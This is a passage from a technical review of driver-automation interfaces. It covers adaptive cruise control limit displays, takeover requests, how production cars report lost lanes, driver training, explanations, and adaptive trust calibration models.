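A confidence bar also leaves out what the automation is short of. Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, tested continuous feedback on how close adaptive cruise control was to its operating limits. One such limit is how hard the system can brake. When a car closes in on a slower vehicle that holds its speed, the steady braking it needs to avoid a collision is:

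braking needed = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × gap)

Suppose the closing speed is 15 meters per second and the system can brake at no more than 3 m/s². If the car has not yet slowed down, it needs to brake at 1.5 m/s² when the gap is 75 meters, which is half the system's limit. At 50 meters it needs three-quarters of the limit, and at 37.5 meters it needs the full 3 m/s². A display of the remaining margin would show the driver the problem growing while there was still time to brake, whereas a warning at the limit would come when the system could brake no harder.

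Forty-eight people used adaptive cruise control in the simulator study. Those with continuous feedback relied on the system more appropriately than those with separate warnings, understood it better and more often acted before a failure. A second experiment compared visual, auditory and combined feedback, and the combination worked best. In an earlier study by the same researchers, *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, drivers with a continuous visual display switched the system off earlier, braked faster and had no collisions. Seppelt's dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009), describes the approach as showing how the current situation affects what the automation can do.

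The crew of Flight 006 had no similar display of how much margin the autopilot had left. But such a display depends on the sensors. In San Antonio, the cruise control did not respond to the stopped Honda, so a display of braking effort would have shown plenty of braking in reserve until the crash.

Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, compared a graded display with a takeover request. Thirty-six people aged 25 to 30 first learned the limits of adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, then made two simulator drives without a display and two with one. For 19 of them, the display was a request to take over that appeared with a loud beep six seconds before a failure. The other 17 saw seven bars in their view of the road throughout the drive. The bars disappeared as the automation became less reliable and turned orange below a marked threshold. People could see the cause of the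 failure coming in only some of the drives.

Both displays improved takeovers compared with no display. When the cause was visible, people appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the bars than with the request. Hopkins had predicted that drivers who saw reliability falling would look at the road for the cause. If that explains the result, a graded display works partly by prompting drivers to look at the road, where they can get better information than the display provides, and it loses this advantage when the cause isn't visible.

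### Lights around the windscreen

Placing a display outside the dashboard can also direct drivers' eyes to the road. Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016), in *Supporting the changing driver's task*, tested this with 37 people aged 20 to 64, using simulated automation for traffic jams that worked at up to 50 km/h. Everyone tried three interfaces. One gave only sounds, another added an icon behind the steering wheel, and the third added lights along the edges of the windscreen and side windows. The lights turned yellow on the side that needed attention and red when the driver had to act. The seat also vibrated when the lights turned red.

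At a motorway merge, the researchers turned off the sounds and compared the visual alerts alone. Nineteen of 23 people (83 percent) detected the lights, and nine of 22 (41 percent) detected the icon. But in two emergencies where the driver had to avoid a crash, the lights brought no benefit. People crashed in 20 percent of attempts with the lights, 15 percent with sounds only and 13 percent with the icon, and these differences could be due to chance.

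Van den Beukel and colleagues suspect that the combination of red light, sound and vibration startled people. Participants reported a fright on five occasions, and 21 people disliked something about how the lights drew their attention, although more people preferred the lights than preferred either alternative. The lights pointed to a hazard without showing what to do about it. That suits a driver who has time to look and decide, but it may not help someone who has to brake at once.

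### Takeover requests

The designer of a Level 3 car must decide how early to request a takeover and what to include in the request. A review cited in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* (Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2019) found that drivers took a median of 2.5 seconds to resume control in urgent situations, but some took up to 15 seconds. A request timed for the average driver would therefore come too late for many people. After resuming control, the driver still has to work out what is happening and choose a maneuver.

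Eriksson and colleagues tested whether visual guidance helps with that choice. Twenty-five people played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove at 110 km/h toward a much slower vehicle. Twelve seconds before the car would have hit that vehicle, the seat vibrated to request a takeover. Faster traffic was approaching in the left lane, sometimes far enough back for the driver to change lanes safely and sometimes so close that the driver had to brake and let it pass. In three of the four conditions, graphics appeared over the road along with the vibration.

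| Graphic over the road | Correct choice when the driver had to brake | Correct choice when the left lane was free | Braked when the left lane was free |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 96% | 12% |
| Blue sphere around the slow vehicle | 79% | 87% | 33% |
| Green carpet on the free lane, or red barrier | 85% | 100% | 3% |
| Green arrow to the left, or red arrow backwards | 84% | 100% | 7% |

People looked at the windscreen after about 1.5 seconds and had a hand on the wheel after about two, with or without the graphics. The carpet and the arrow improved what people did next, and they changed lanes about 1.5 seconds sooner than with the vibration alone. Highlighting the slow vehicle with a sphere made responses worse when the lane was free, perhaps because people took the sphere as a sign of danger and braked.

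The advice in this experiment was always right. In a real car, the sensors that have just reached their limit may also be the ones that check the next lane, and a green arrow pointing into traffic would be worse than no arrow. A designer should show such advice only when the car can still check the lane independently of whatever has failed. People also looked straight ahead more when they had the carpet or the arrow, which may mean they checked their mirrors less.

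Getting drivers to look up sooner does not necessarily get them to take control sooner. Gaspar and colleagues blacked out the trivia tablet 0.3 seconds before half of the takeover requests in their experiment. When the tablet went dark, drivers looked up sooner but took control later than when it stayed on.

*Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation* (Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US research charity AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, reviews 96 interfaces and makes ten recommendations.

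| Aspect | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Senses | Use more than one sense |
| Senses | Use visual displays for continuous status and detailed information, with standard symbols in preference to text |
| Senses | Add sound or vibration to redirect attention in critical situations, and don't require drivers to keep watching the display |
| Content | Show clearly and continuously whether the system is on, off or available |
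| Content | Direct the driver to the source of danger, and put urgent information close to the line of sight |
| Content | Give the reason for a takeover request, or the limit that the system has reached |
| Content | Support the driver's decisions, and prevent accidental activation or deactivation |
| Timing | Leave enough time to regain control safely |
| Timing | Match the alert's intensity to the urgency, and increase it as time runs out |
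| Timing | Use stages, such as a visual alert followed by a sound |

The review also recommends showing drivers specific limits rather than a general confidence level. Drivers can learn what to look for from a message such as "lane markings end ahead", but not from "confidence 40 percent". The recommendation is sensible, but only 2 percent of the 96 interfaces put specific limits first, and 2 percent showed what a sensor failure would mean and what the driver should do. Most of the interfaces dealt with requests to take over, and 59 percent were for Level 3. The recommendations are therefore better supported for a car that can announce its limits than for a Level 2 car that may not detect them.

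### Whether production cars report a lost lane

In these simulator experiments, researchers scripted the failures and chose what the display showed. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) examined what cars on sale report on real roads. They used about 11 hours (39,800 seconds) of driving in 13 models from Toyota (including Lexus), Hyundai and Honda. All had lane keeping assist, which combines with adaptive cruise control to make a Level 2 system.

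A device on the windscreen filmed the road and ran openpilot, an independent driver assistance program that calculates its own confidence in the lane lines. The researchers also had data from the car's internal network, including the lane status and the driver's steering torque. They had no record of the truth, because nobody can establish for every second whether the markings were clear enough for a camera to detect. Instead, they treated three signals as imperfect tests for the same hidden condition, which they called degraded perceivability:

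- the car's status reads "not detected"
- openpilot's confidence is below 0.5
- the driver steers unusually hard within the next three seconds

Medical researchers use the same method, called a latent-class model, to evaluate diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. If all three signals respond to poor markings, they will coincide more often than chance would produce, and the pattern of agreement reveals how accurate each one is. Let P be the share of seconds that are degraded, S each signal's sensitivity and F its false alarm rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. If the signals make their errors independently, then:

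share of seconds with all three signals = P × S₁ × S₂ × S₃ + (1 − P) × F₁ × F₂ × F₃

Similar equations describe the other seven combinations of signals. The eight shares add up to 100 percent, so only seven are independent, and the model has seven unknowns: P, three sensitivities and three false alarm rates. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed shares.

The model estimated P, the share of seconds that were degraded, at 13 percent. It estimated a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.84 for the car's status, 0.80 and 0.99 for openpilot's confidence, and 0.29 and 0.94 for hard steering. With these values, all three signals should occur together in about 1.4 percent of seconds, and almost all of those would be degraded. The status should be the only signal in about 14 percent of seconds, and only 6 percent of those would be degraded.

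The display reported fewer than half of the degraded seconds. It also completely missed half of the episodes in which openpilot's confidence stayed low for at least two seconds. When it did report an episode, it usually did so immediately, so missing reports were a bigger problem than late ones. Results varied widely by make.

| | All | Toyota | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the status | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
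| Specificity of the status | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Low-confidence episodes it never reported | 50% | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Silent seconds per hour | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |

A silent second is one in which the status reads "detected" while openpilot's confidence is low. Toyota's figures are weaker than its sensitivity suggests. Its status also read "not detected" in a quarter of the good seconds, so some of its correct reports would have happened by chance.

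The status did not consistently follow the condition of the paint either. After adjustment for other conditions, Hyundai's showed "not detected" in 23 percent of seconds on faded markings and 14 percent on clear ones, while Toyota's showed it in 21 percent on faded markings and 31 percent on clear ones. This may be because Toyota's status recovers faster on faded markings, but the evidence is weak. A designer needs to know both how often the status is lost and how long it takes to return, because ten six-second outages add up to the same total as one lasting a minute.

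### What the estimates depend on

Estimating seven unknowns from seven numbers leaves no data to test the assumption that the errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful for the two cameras because poor light or faint paint could easily mislead both at once. When Yang and colleagues allowed the two cameras' errors to be related, the status's estimated sensitivity fell to between 0.39 and 0.45, so their conclusion held.

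They did not report a similar check for openpilot's confidence and the driver's steering. Sharp turns could link the two, since they require hard steering and may also make lane lines harder for a camera to find. About half of all silent seconds occurred while the driver was steering through a sharp turn, so the hidden condition may partly be that the car is turning. A simpler count leaves out the steering signal: of the 4,054 seconds in which openpilot's confidence was low, the status read "not detected" in 1,818, or 45 percent. This supports the estimate of 0.47 but also shows that the result depends mostly on disagreement between two cameras, either of which can be wrong.

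The comparison between makes needs particular caution. Honda's results come from 80 one-minute clips of a single model, and cars of different makes drove on different roads. Toyota's network carries the state of the display, but Honda's carries a probability, and the researchers counted anything below 0.5 as "not detected." If Honda's icon changes at a different value, the table doesn't match what Honda drivers saw.

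The data also come from a collection of drives that were hard for lane keeping, recorded partly in rental cars around Tampa, Florida, and partly by openpilot users across the US. The 13 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often an ordinary driver encounters poor markings.

### When nobody is steering

In 78 percent of silent seconds, the driver was already steering, so a missing report probably did little harm. It matters more in the other 22 percent, or 48 seconds per hour. Yang and colleagues classed the driver as not in control when steering torque over the next three seconds stayed below the car's median. They compared these silent seconds with others in which the driver was not steering but both cameras indicated that the lane was visible.

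The standard deviation of the car's lane position over the next three seconds had a median of 12.2 cm after a silent second and 4.2 cm otherwise. Part of that gap reflects different roads and speeds. After adjustment for speed, bends and vehicle model, the position varied about 60 percent more after a silent second. The car moved sideways by more than half a meter after 46 percent of silent seconds, compared with 6 percent of other seconds. Most of these silent seconds occurred on city streets at moderate speed, and only 11 percent occurred on highways.

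Some of the extra movement may be measurement error. The researchers calculated the car's position from openpilot's lane readings, which are noisier when its confidence is low, as it is in every silent second. They point out that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight. This makes measurement error a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because openpilot's confidence was low in those cases too. Precise satellite positioning would show how much of the movement was real.

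### Why most reports can be wrong

False reports of a lost lane, like false distraction alerts, can outnumber correct ones when real problems are rare. The table applies the overall sensitivity of 0.47 and specificity of 0.84 to an hour of driving, first with the study's problem rate of 13 percent and then with 2 percent, which might be closer to an ordinary commute.

| In one hour (3,600 seconds) | 13% degraded | 2% degraded |
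|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds | 468 | 72 |
| Correctly reported as "not detected" | 220 | 34 |
| Silent | 248 | 38 |
| Good seconds wrongly reported as "not detected" | 501 | 564 |
| Share of "not detected" seconds that are right | about 30% | about 6% |
| Share of "detected" seconds that are right | about 91% | about 99% |

In an hour on the easier roads, the driver would see 34 seconds of correct reports and 564 seconds of false ones. The time spent on false reports may be lower, since specificity could well be higher where the markings are good. The seconds also come in runs, so the driver would not see hundreds of separate alerts, but if each false report lasted ten seconds, there would still be about 56 of them.

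The last row shows that on easy roads, a "detected" status is right 99 percent of the time even though the display misses more than half of the trouble, because trouble is rare there. Drivers can therefore learn from long experience that the green icon is dependable while learning almost nothing about what it will show when the markings fail.

### Reducing both false alarms and silence

With a single cutoff, a designer can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Raising the cutoff makes the status read "not detected" more often, which catches more lost lanes but adds false reports. Even catching every lost lane would do little for the driver's confidence in the reports. If 2 percent of seconds are degraded, raising sensitivity from 0.47 to 1 while specificity stays at 0.84 would make only 11 percent of the reports right. Raising only specificity, to 0.99, would make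 about half of them right, but the display would still miss 53 percent of the degraded seconds. Honda's figures suggest that a carmaker can improve both, so better detection is part of the answer, along with the choice of cutoff.

Until detection improves, the designer can vary how the car reports a problem. Carsten and Martens want a sound whenever the automation's status changes, but 56 false chimes an hour would lead many drivers to ignore the sound or switch the system off. A subtle visual change is better for a brief dip in confidence, and the car can reserve the sound for a loss that persists or occurs when the driver is not steering. Waiting one second before sounding the alert would filter out momentary dips, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 meters in that time. The car already measures steering torque, so it can omit the sound when the driver is turning at a junction and play it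 when the driver has left the steering to the automation.

None of these rules helps with a failure that the software does not detect. A green icon should therefore mean only that the system is on and has detected something it classifies as lane lines. Drivers need to know this before they rely on the system, because at Level 2 their own view of the road is the only check on errors the software misses.

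## Teaching drivers the limits and adjusting explanations to their trust

Drivers can learn what a green lane icon means from a manual, a lesson or the first time it misleads them. In focus groups for AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025), owners of partly automated cars said they had learned mainly by trial and error. This works for limits drivers meet every week, such as a lane system that stops working on tight bends. It is a poor way to learn about rare ones, because few drivers ever come across a stopped car in their lane at 120 km/h, and the first encounter may be fatal.

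### First descriptions and what experience does to them

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers chose 51 drivers from 396 applicants, split them into three matched groups, and gave each group a different description of the same adaptive cruise control. One description covered all the potential failures, another left them out, and the third was wrong and included problems the system did not have. All the drivers then used the system repeatedly.

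*Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a thesis on this research, reports that drivers who started with incomplete or incorrect ideas of the system gradually came to understand it realistically. But the more they had to revise their ideas, the less they trusted and accepted the system. The idealized description raised trust only at the start, and trust then fell steadily as drivers met unexpected limits. Carmakers therefore gain little, even in customer satisfaction, by leaving a system's failures out of the brochure.

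As drivers gained experience, problems they had read about but never met on the road also tended to drop out of their mental models. This is useful when the problem was invented, but real, rare problems fade in the same way. Describing a rare limit once, when the customer collects the car, is therefore not enough.

Knowing a specific limit, such as that the car may not brake for a stationary vehicle, may also help drivers more than knowing only that the technology is imperfect. In *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, a study of 26 drivers, Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found that drivers' mental model of the system affected how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not.

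### Lessons in the car

Training helps only if drivers take it. In the AAA Foundation study, researchers asked people to drive a 2023 Ford Mustang Mach-E, which they believed was a prototype, along a 107-mile (172 km) route and to use its partial automation. The researchers offered training but did not tell anyone to use it. Half the drivers could watch a video while parked, and the other half could play short interactive messages at set points along the route. Everyone also had a flip-book on the passenger seat.

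More than 80 percent of drivers given the interactive training completed most or all of it, and drivers were more likely to report using it than the video or the flip-book. But people in a study have more reason to cooperate than people driving to work, and the researchers chose a quiet route and safe places to start each message. They did not test whether the training improved anyone's driving.

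*Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) compared a digital tutor with a brochure in a simulator study of 38 people. Half of them read the brochure, which described five automated functions, for ten minutes. The other half got the same information from the tutor, which combined a recorded voice with pictures on the windscreen. The tutor introduced each function on an empty, straight road, repeated the relevant limit as the driver approached a situation where it applied, and commented afterwards on what the driver had done. Before a patch of fog, for example, it repeated that the car does not work reliably in fog, but it never told the driver to switch the automation off.

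In each scenario, drivers had to decide whether to use the automation. The tutor was active only in the first session. A second session followed after a short break, and a third two weeks later, when 11 people from each group returned.

| | First session | Third session |
|---|---|---|
| Automation on when unsafe, brochure group | 28% | 14% |
| Automation on when unsafe, tutor group | 14% | 5% |
| Automation off when safe, brochure group | 39% | 16% |
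| Automation off when safe, tutor group | 35% | 34% |

The tutor halved dangerous reliance in the first session, though part of this was prompting rather than learning, since drivers heard about the limit just before they needed it. In the second session, without the tutor, the gap was smaller, with 16 cases of dangerous reliance in the brochure group and 12 in the tutor group. By the third session, the tutor group was switching the automation off unnecessarily about twice as often as the brochure group.

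This finding of under-trust is tentative because it rests on 15 unnecessary takeovers in one group against 7 in the other, and the test that found a difference treated repeated choices by the same 22 people as independent. The largest gap came on an ordinary highway with other traffic, where five people from the tutor group and one from the brochure group switched off the automation. Many drivers in both groups also switched it off at an intersection that the car could handle, and several said they thought nearby buildings might block the cameras. In the first session, they had driven through an intersection where houses did block the cameras, so they seem to have learned a true limit and applied it too widely.

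The tutor group made the safer kind of mistake, because at Level 2 an unnecessary takeover is usually only inconvenient, while misplaced reliance can cause a crash. Still, drivers who keep switching a system off may stop using it. A tutor that reactivated occasionally could point out similar-looking places where the system does work. Boelhouwer and colleagues also propose describing rare hazards when the driver is in a similar but more common situation, which would help drivers remember limits they never encounter.

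### Explaining what the car does

Lessons cover the system in general, but drivers may also want to know why the car is braking at a particular moment. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested two kinds of explanation in *Why did my car just do that?*, with 64 students driving a simulated car that braked by itself for obstacles. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and the last heard nothing.

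Drivers who heard only what the car was doing steered worst. They ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both what it was doing and why. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing "Car is braking" encourages drivers to feel that the car is in charge. Drivers who heard only the reason accepted the car more but steered no better than those who heard nothing. Those who heard both messages steered best, but the combination also made them anxious, perhaps because it gave them too much to take in at once.

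The steering result is weaker than it looks because each group had about 16 people and only one of six driving measures, the road-edge count, differed. That count also measures steering, whereas the messages were about braking. The preference for reasons is easier to accept, and it fits the advice to name a specific limit on the status display instead of a general confidence level.

Researchers at the University of Michigan found that explanations increased trust only when the car gave them before acting, DBusiness reported. Lionel Robert, an information systems researcher, said that "explanations after the fact don't seem to do much." He was talking about trust, though, and a later explanation can still teach. A car can't explain a silent failure in advance, so if it fails to slow for a stopped vehicle, the driver needs to learn afterward that this is a permanent limit and not a one-off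 fault.

### Explanations that are wrong

If a car brakes for a shadow and announces an obstacle, a driver watching the road learns that the system makes errors, but a driver looking at a phone may conclude that it has just prevented a crash.

One protection is evidence that people can check for themselves. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, tested this outside driving, in an online game where people searched buildings for gunmen with the help of a robot whose advice was wrong 30 percent of the time. The robot gave a bare report, a report with a reading of the danger level, or a report with that reading and seven thermal images from inside the building. With the images, people made the best decisions but took the longest. In most situations, the images also made trusting players more likely to lose trust, which the researchers attribute to better-informed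 decisions.

Language models make this problem harder because they can produce a fluent reason for almost anything. In a 2026 review that reports no new experiment, Feng warns that plausible wording can change a driver's confidence without changing what the car can do. A successful conversation after a driving error might restore acceptance before the car's driving has improved. Good route advice might also increase reliance on the steering because both come through the same interface, though Feng presents this as something to investigate.

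Wording can also change who seems responsible. A Level 2 car should never tell its driver "You can continue reading," because the driver must keep watching the road, but a model that rephrases the car's messages might produce such a sentence by accident. Some researchers are working on checks that compare a system's stated reasoning with the path the car plans to take. Until those checks are dependable, a carmaker could let a model answer questions about the route but take every sentence about the driver's duties from a fixed, tested list.

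### How trust falls and recovers

Trust changes during a single drive. Researchers at Ulm University in Germany measured this in two simulator experiments published in 2019. Participants played games on a tablet while the car drove, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 at regular intervals. For some groups, the automation malfunctioned halfway through, and the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

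| | Before the malfunction | Just after it | At the next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, no explanation beforehand | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Experiment 2, explanation beforehand | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Among drivers given no explanation, trust fell by about half a point when something went wrong, then returned to its old level. When nothing went wrong, it tended to rise during the drive, from 4.9 to 5.7 in the first experiment. Trust barely changed among drivers who had learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and who had practiced a malfunction. Hearing about the weakness in advance did not noticeably lower their initial trust either, which should reassure carmakers that fear disclosing a weakness will put customers off.

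Practice alone probably does not explain the difference, because participants in the first experiment had also practiced a malfunction, without hearing its cause, and their trust still fell. But the two groups that experienced a malfunction in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people, and the researchers looked at the pattern within each group without directly testing whether trust fell more in one than in the other.

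Steady trust can still be poorly calibrated. If a white truck has just blinded the sensors, the next one may too, so a driver whose trust recovers within minutes may be ignoring useful evidence. The malfunction was also harmless and clearly announced, so the experiments do not show how trust changes after a silent failure that nearly causes a crash.

### Choosing how much to show

Extra information can support trust, but it also adds to the driver's workload, so the right amount varies with the driver and the road. Akash, Jain and Misu (2020), in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation*, let software make the choice. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for making a series of decisions when some of the important facts are hidden. Their model consists of:

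- states: the driver's trust is low or high, and so is their workload, and the car cannot observe either directly
- observations: whether the driver is relying on the automation or has taken over, and whether they are looking at the road, a vehicle, a pedestrian, the sidewalk or something else
- actions: the car shows or hides colored boxes around vehicles and pedestrians (the model also takes in the automation's reliability and the presence of pedestrians, which the software cannot change)
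- a reward: a score for each combination of trust and reliability

| | Low reliability | Medium reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| High trust | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The researchers fitted the model to data from ten people, who each passed through 24 simulated intersections. They classed the car's reliability as high if it halted more than 15 meters before the stop line and low if it halted less than 5 meters before it.

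To make a decision, the software first updates its estimate of the driver's state. In the fitted model, drivers with low trust always took over, so if the automation is still on, the software concludes that trust is high. Suppose that the driver is also looking at pedestrians and the sidewalk, which the model associates with high workload, and that the car has just stopped 3 meters from the line. The software then compares its two options. Suppose, for illustration, that trust would stay high with a probability of 0.9 if it shows the boxes and 0.7 if it hides them. Looking one step ahead, the expected scores are:

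show the boxes: 0.1 × (+1) + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8

hide the boxes: 0.3 × (+1) + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

The software hides the boxes, which lowers excessive trust but also removes the outlines around pedestrians just when the car is driving badly. The probabilities are only an example, but in simulations with the fitted model, the boxes kept trust high when reliability was low. Akash and colleagues explain that the boxes let people make better-informed decisions. If so, some of that trust was deserved, even though it counts as an error in the reward table. Workload is not in the table, so it affects the choice only through its influence on trust.

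The search game used a better reward, based mainly on the time players lost. Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armor and 7 in heavy armor, whether or not gunmen were inside, but meeting gunmen in light armor added 20 seconds. When the robot reported no gunmen, it was right 70 percent of the time, so following its advice to wear light armor took 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average. Players who had only the robot's report would therefore have been faster on average ignoring its all-clear and wearing heavy armor, and software that only raised their trust would have slowed them down.

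This version also shows how much one choice can change the estimate. The model gave a new player an 87 percent chance of having high trust. Trusting players rejected the robot's advice 2.13 percent of the time, and distrusting players 99.7 percent. If trust does not change in the meantime, a single rejection reduces the chance of high trust to:

(0.871 × 0.0213) ÷ (0.871 × 0.0213 + 0.129 × 0.997) = about 13 percent

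In tests with 197 people, the adaptive versions fell between always showing the images and always showing the bare report in both decision quality and speed. Akash and colleagues therefore gave designers a way to choose a compromise, but not one that was best on both measures.

### Fitting the model to one driver

A model of the average person may suit few drivers. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, fitted a separate model to each of 16 people in a simulated Level 3 car. The model tracks trust, perceived risk and workload on continuous scales, using the same kind of equation as their 2026 method for estimating these states. It then applies a rule that the driver uses the automation if trust is above a personal threshold, perceived risk is below a second, or workload is above a third. The model needs only 12 numbers per driver.

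Jeevanandam and Jain compare a driver X, with trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, with a driver Y, with trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. Suppose that the trust of both changes every second as follows, where roadworks is 1 inside a construction zone and 0 outside:

next trust = 0.98 × current trust − 0.008 × roadworks + 0.01

Inside the zone, Y's trust falls below the threshold after 15 seconds and X's after 69. The model predicts that each driver will then switch the automation off, unless perceived risk or workload leads them to keep it on. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest giving someone like X more notice before a takeover, because drivers who trust the automation too much tend to take over poorly.

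When they fitted the model to most of a drive, it matched the use of automation more than 80 percent of the time for 13 of the 16 people. It was less accurate at predicting new behavior. When they fitted it to the first half of the data and tested it on the second, using the seven people it had described best, accuracy was above 80 percent for four but 67, 41 and 36 percent for the other three. The last two figures are worse than tossing a coin. A car that adjusted its explanations based on such predictions would often give drivers the wrong amount of information.

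### Drivers who knew the limits and still crashed

Teaching drivers the automation's limits is useful only if they act on what they know. In experiments published in 2018, researchers at Volvo Cars tested whether drivers do this, using 106 of its employees on a Swedish test track. The car followed another for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, almost always without error. The lead car then swerved to reveal an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag about three seconds ahead.

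The first 30 people received brief instructions and no attention reminders, and their car braked by itself. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The other 76 had to avoid the obstacle themselves. Of these, 16 had read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility, and 60 had received half an hour of training, mostly between a day and two weeks earlier, that included a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle. All 76 received reminders when they looked away, and half of the trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

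The reminders kept drivers looking at the road 93 percent of the time shortly before the obstacle appeared, but 21 of the 76 drivers still hit it while looking toward it. The crash rate was 31 percent after the manual and 27 percent after the training. Among the trained drivers, nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not. Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realized too late that they needed to act, and some had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

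An earlier error did not put everyone on guard either. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane for the 16 people who had read the manual, and six did not steer back. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. This fits the quick recovery of trust in the Ulm experiments.

The 28 percent crash rate may not carry over to real roads. The participants worked for the carmaker, two test leaders sat in the car, and drivers may react differently to a garbage bag than to a person. Two participants said they had chosen not to intervene. Nobody faced the obstacle without any instruction or automatic braking, so the experiments cannot show how many crashes the training prevented. People who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the others, but they gave these ratings afterwards and may have been explaining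 their own inaction.

The result is still strong evidence against using explanation as the main safeguard. The drivers had half an hour of training that described the limits, followed by half an hour of smooth driving that suggested there were none. The digital tutor's results do not overturn this conclusion, because its users knew they had to make a decision about the automation every few minutes, while a driver on a long motorway trip has no such cue. Designers should still teach the limits, since most of the Volvo drivers avoided the obstacle, but they should assume that a sizeable minority of attentive, well-informed drivers will wait for the car to act. For hazards that can kill, the car needs another safeguard, such as shared steering that keeps the driver involved or a rule that prevents the system from switching on in conditions it cannot handle.

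### Calibrating trust or manipulating it

Every interface influences trust, even if nobody designed it to. Adaptive systems raise a further concern because they choose what to show based on how it will affect the driver's attitude. In the worked example, the software hid the boxes around pedestrians to lower the driver's trust, even though the pedestrians were still there.

Carmakers also benefit from high trust, because customers who trust a system are more likely to use it and pay for it. Someone could turn the decision model into a sales tool by replacing the six numbers in its reward table with a point for every minute the automation stays on. The model would then use the same estimates of trust and workload to discourage drivers from taking over, and drivers would have no way to notice the change.

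A designer can limit this risk by rewarding correct decisions, as the search game did, and by letting the software adjust only the timing and detail of an explanation. The car should keep showing the hazards and failures it has detected, however much the driver trusts it. The carmaker should also record which messages the software chose and why, so that a regulator can check them. It could test whether each message would still work if the driver knew why the software had chosen it. "Lane markings end ahead" passes that test, unlike hiding the outline of a pedestrian.

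## Deciding when to help and when to take over

The Volvo test-track experiments showed that attentive drivers who know the automation's limits may still fail to act. The designer therefore has to decide when the car should act instead, and how forcefully.

### Responses in order of force

| Response | Example | Who holds authority | How the driver gets it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn earlier | A collision warning sounds sooner because the driver is looking away | The driver | The driver never loses it |
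| Assist | The car adds braking force or pulls the wheel toward the lane | Both | By steering or braking against the car's input |
| Refuse an input | The wheel resists a lane change into the path of a faster car | The car, for that input only | By steering harder, if the design allows it, or when the hazard has passed |
| Take control | The car brakes by itself for a vehicle ahead | The car, usually for a few seconds | By a firm input, or when the emergency is over |
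| Stop the car | The car slows to a standstill because the driver does not respond | The car | By a deliberate action that shows the driver is fit to drive |

A stronger response prevents more harm when the driver is failing, but does more harm when the driver is not. This tradeoff matters most when the car refuses an input, because it is then blocking something the driver is trying to do. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) distinguishes two ways of refusing an input. With hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. With soft protection, the wheel becomes stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by pushing harder, much as with shared steering.

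Soft protection lets the driver override the car, which is useful when the car is wrong. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, compared it with spoken or other audible warnings in a simulator. Both helped, but warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, and drivers who misread the situation could override the soft protection when the car was right.

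### What triggers a change

A designer can fix the division of work between the driver and the automation or let it change during the drive. The second approach is called adaptive automation. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, argue that a fixed division is not enough, because road conditions change and a driver's performance can decline. An adaptive system needs a trigger for each change in the division of work.

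One possible trigger is a critical event, a danger the designer has defined in advance, such as a gap closing so fast that the driver has almost no time to brake. The car can detect such an event without inferring what the driver is thinking, but it can only respond late. Measured performance, such as drifting within the lane, can give earlier warning, but drift no longer measures the driver's performance once the car is steering.

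Estimates of the driver's state may come earlier still, but they are less certain. In *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, Inagaki (2008) gives the example of nose-tip temperature, which falls in some people when their workload is high. It also falls when they are tense, so the software needs other signals and has to adjust to each driver.

A model of the driver can also predict what they are about to do. Inagaki describes one that infers a truck driver's intention to change lanes from the number of glances at the side mirror in the past ten seconds. The model can detect this intention a couple of seconds before the truck starts to change lanes.

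Designers have to decide whether a trigger should shift control to the operator or to the automation. De Winter and colleagues mention cars that could return to manual driving when physiological signals suggest distraction. Such a car would give drivers more to do when they were least ready for it. Slowing down or issuing an earlier warning would usually be safer.

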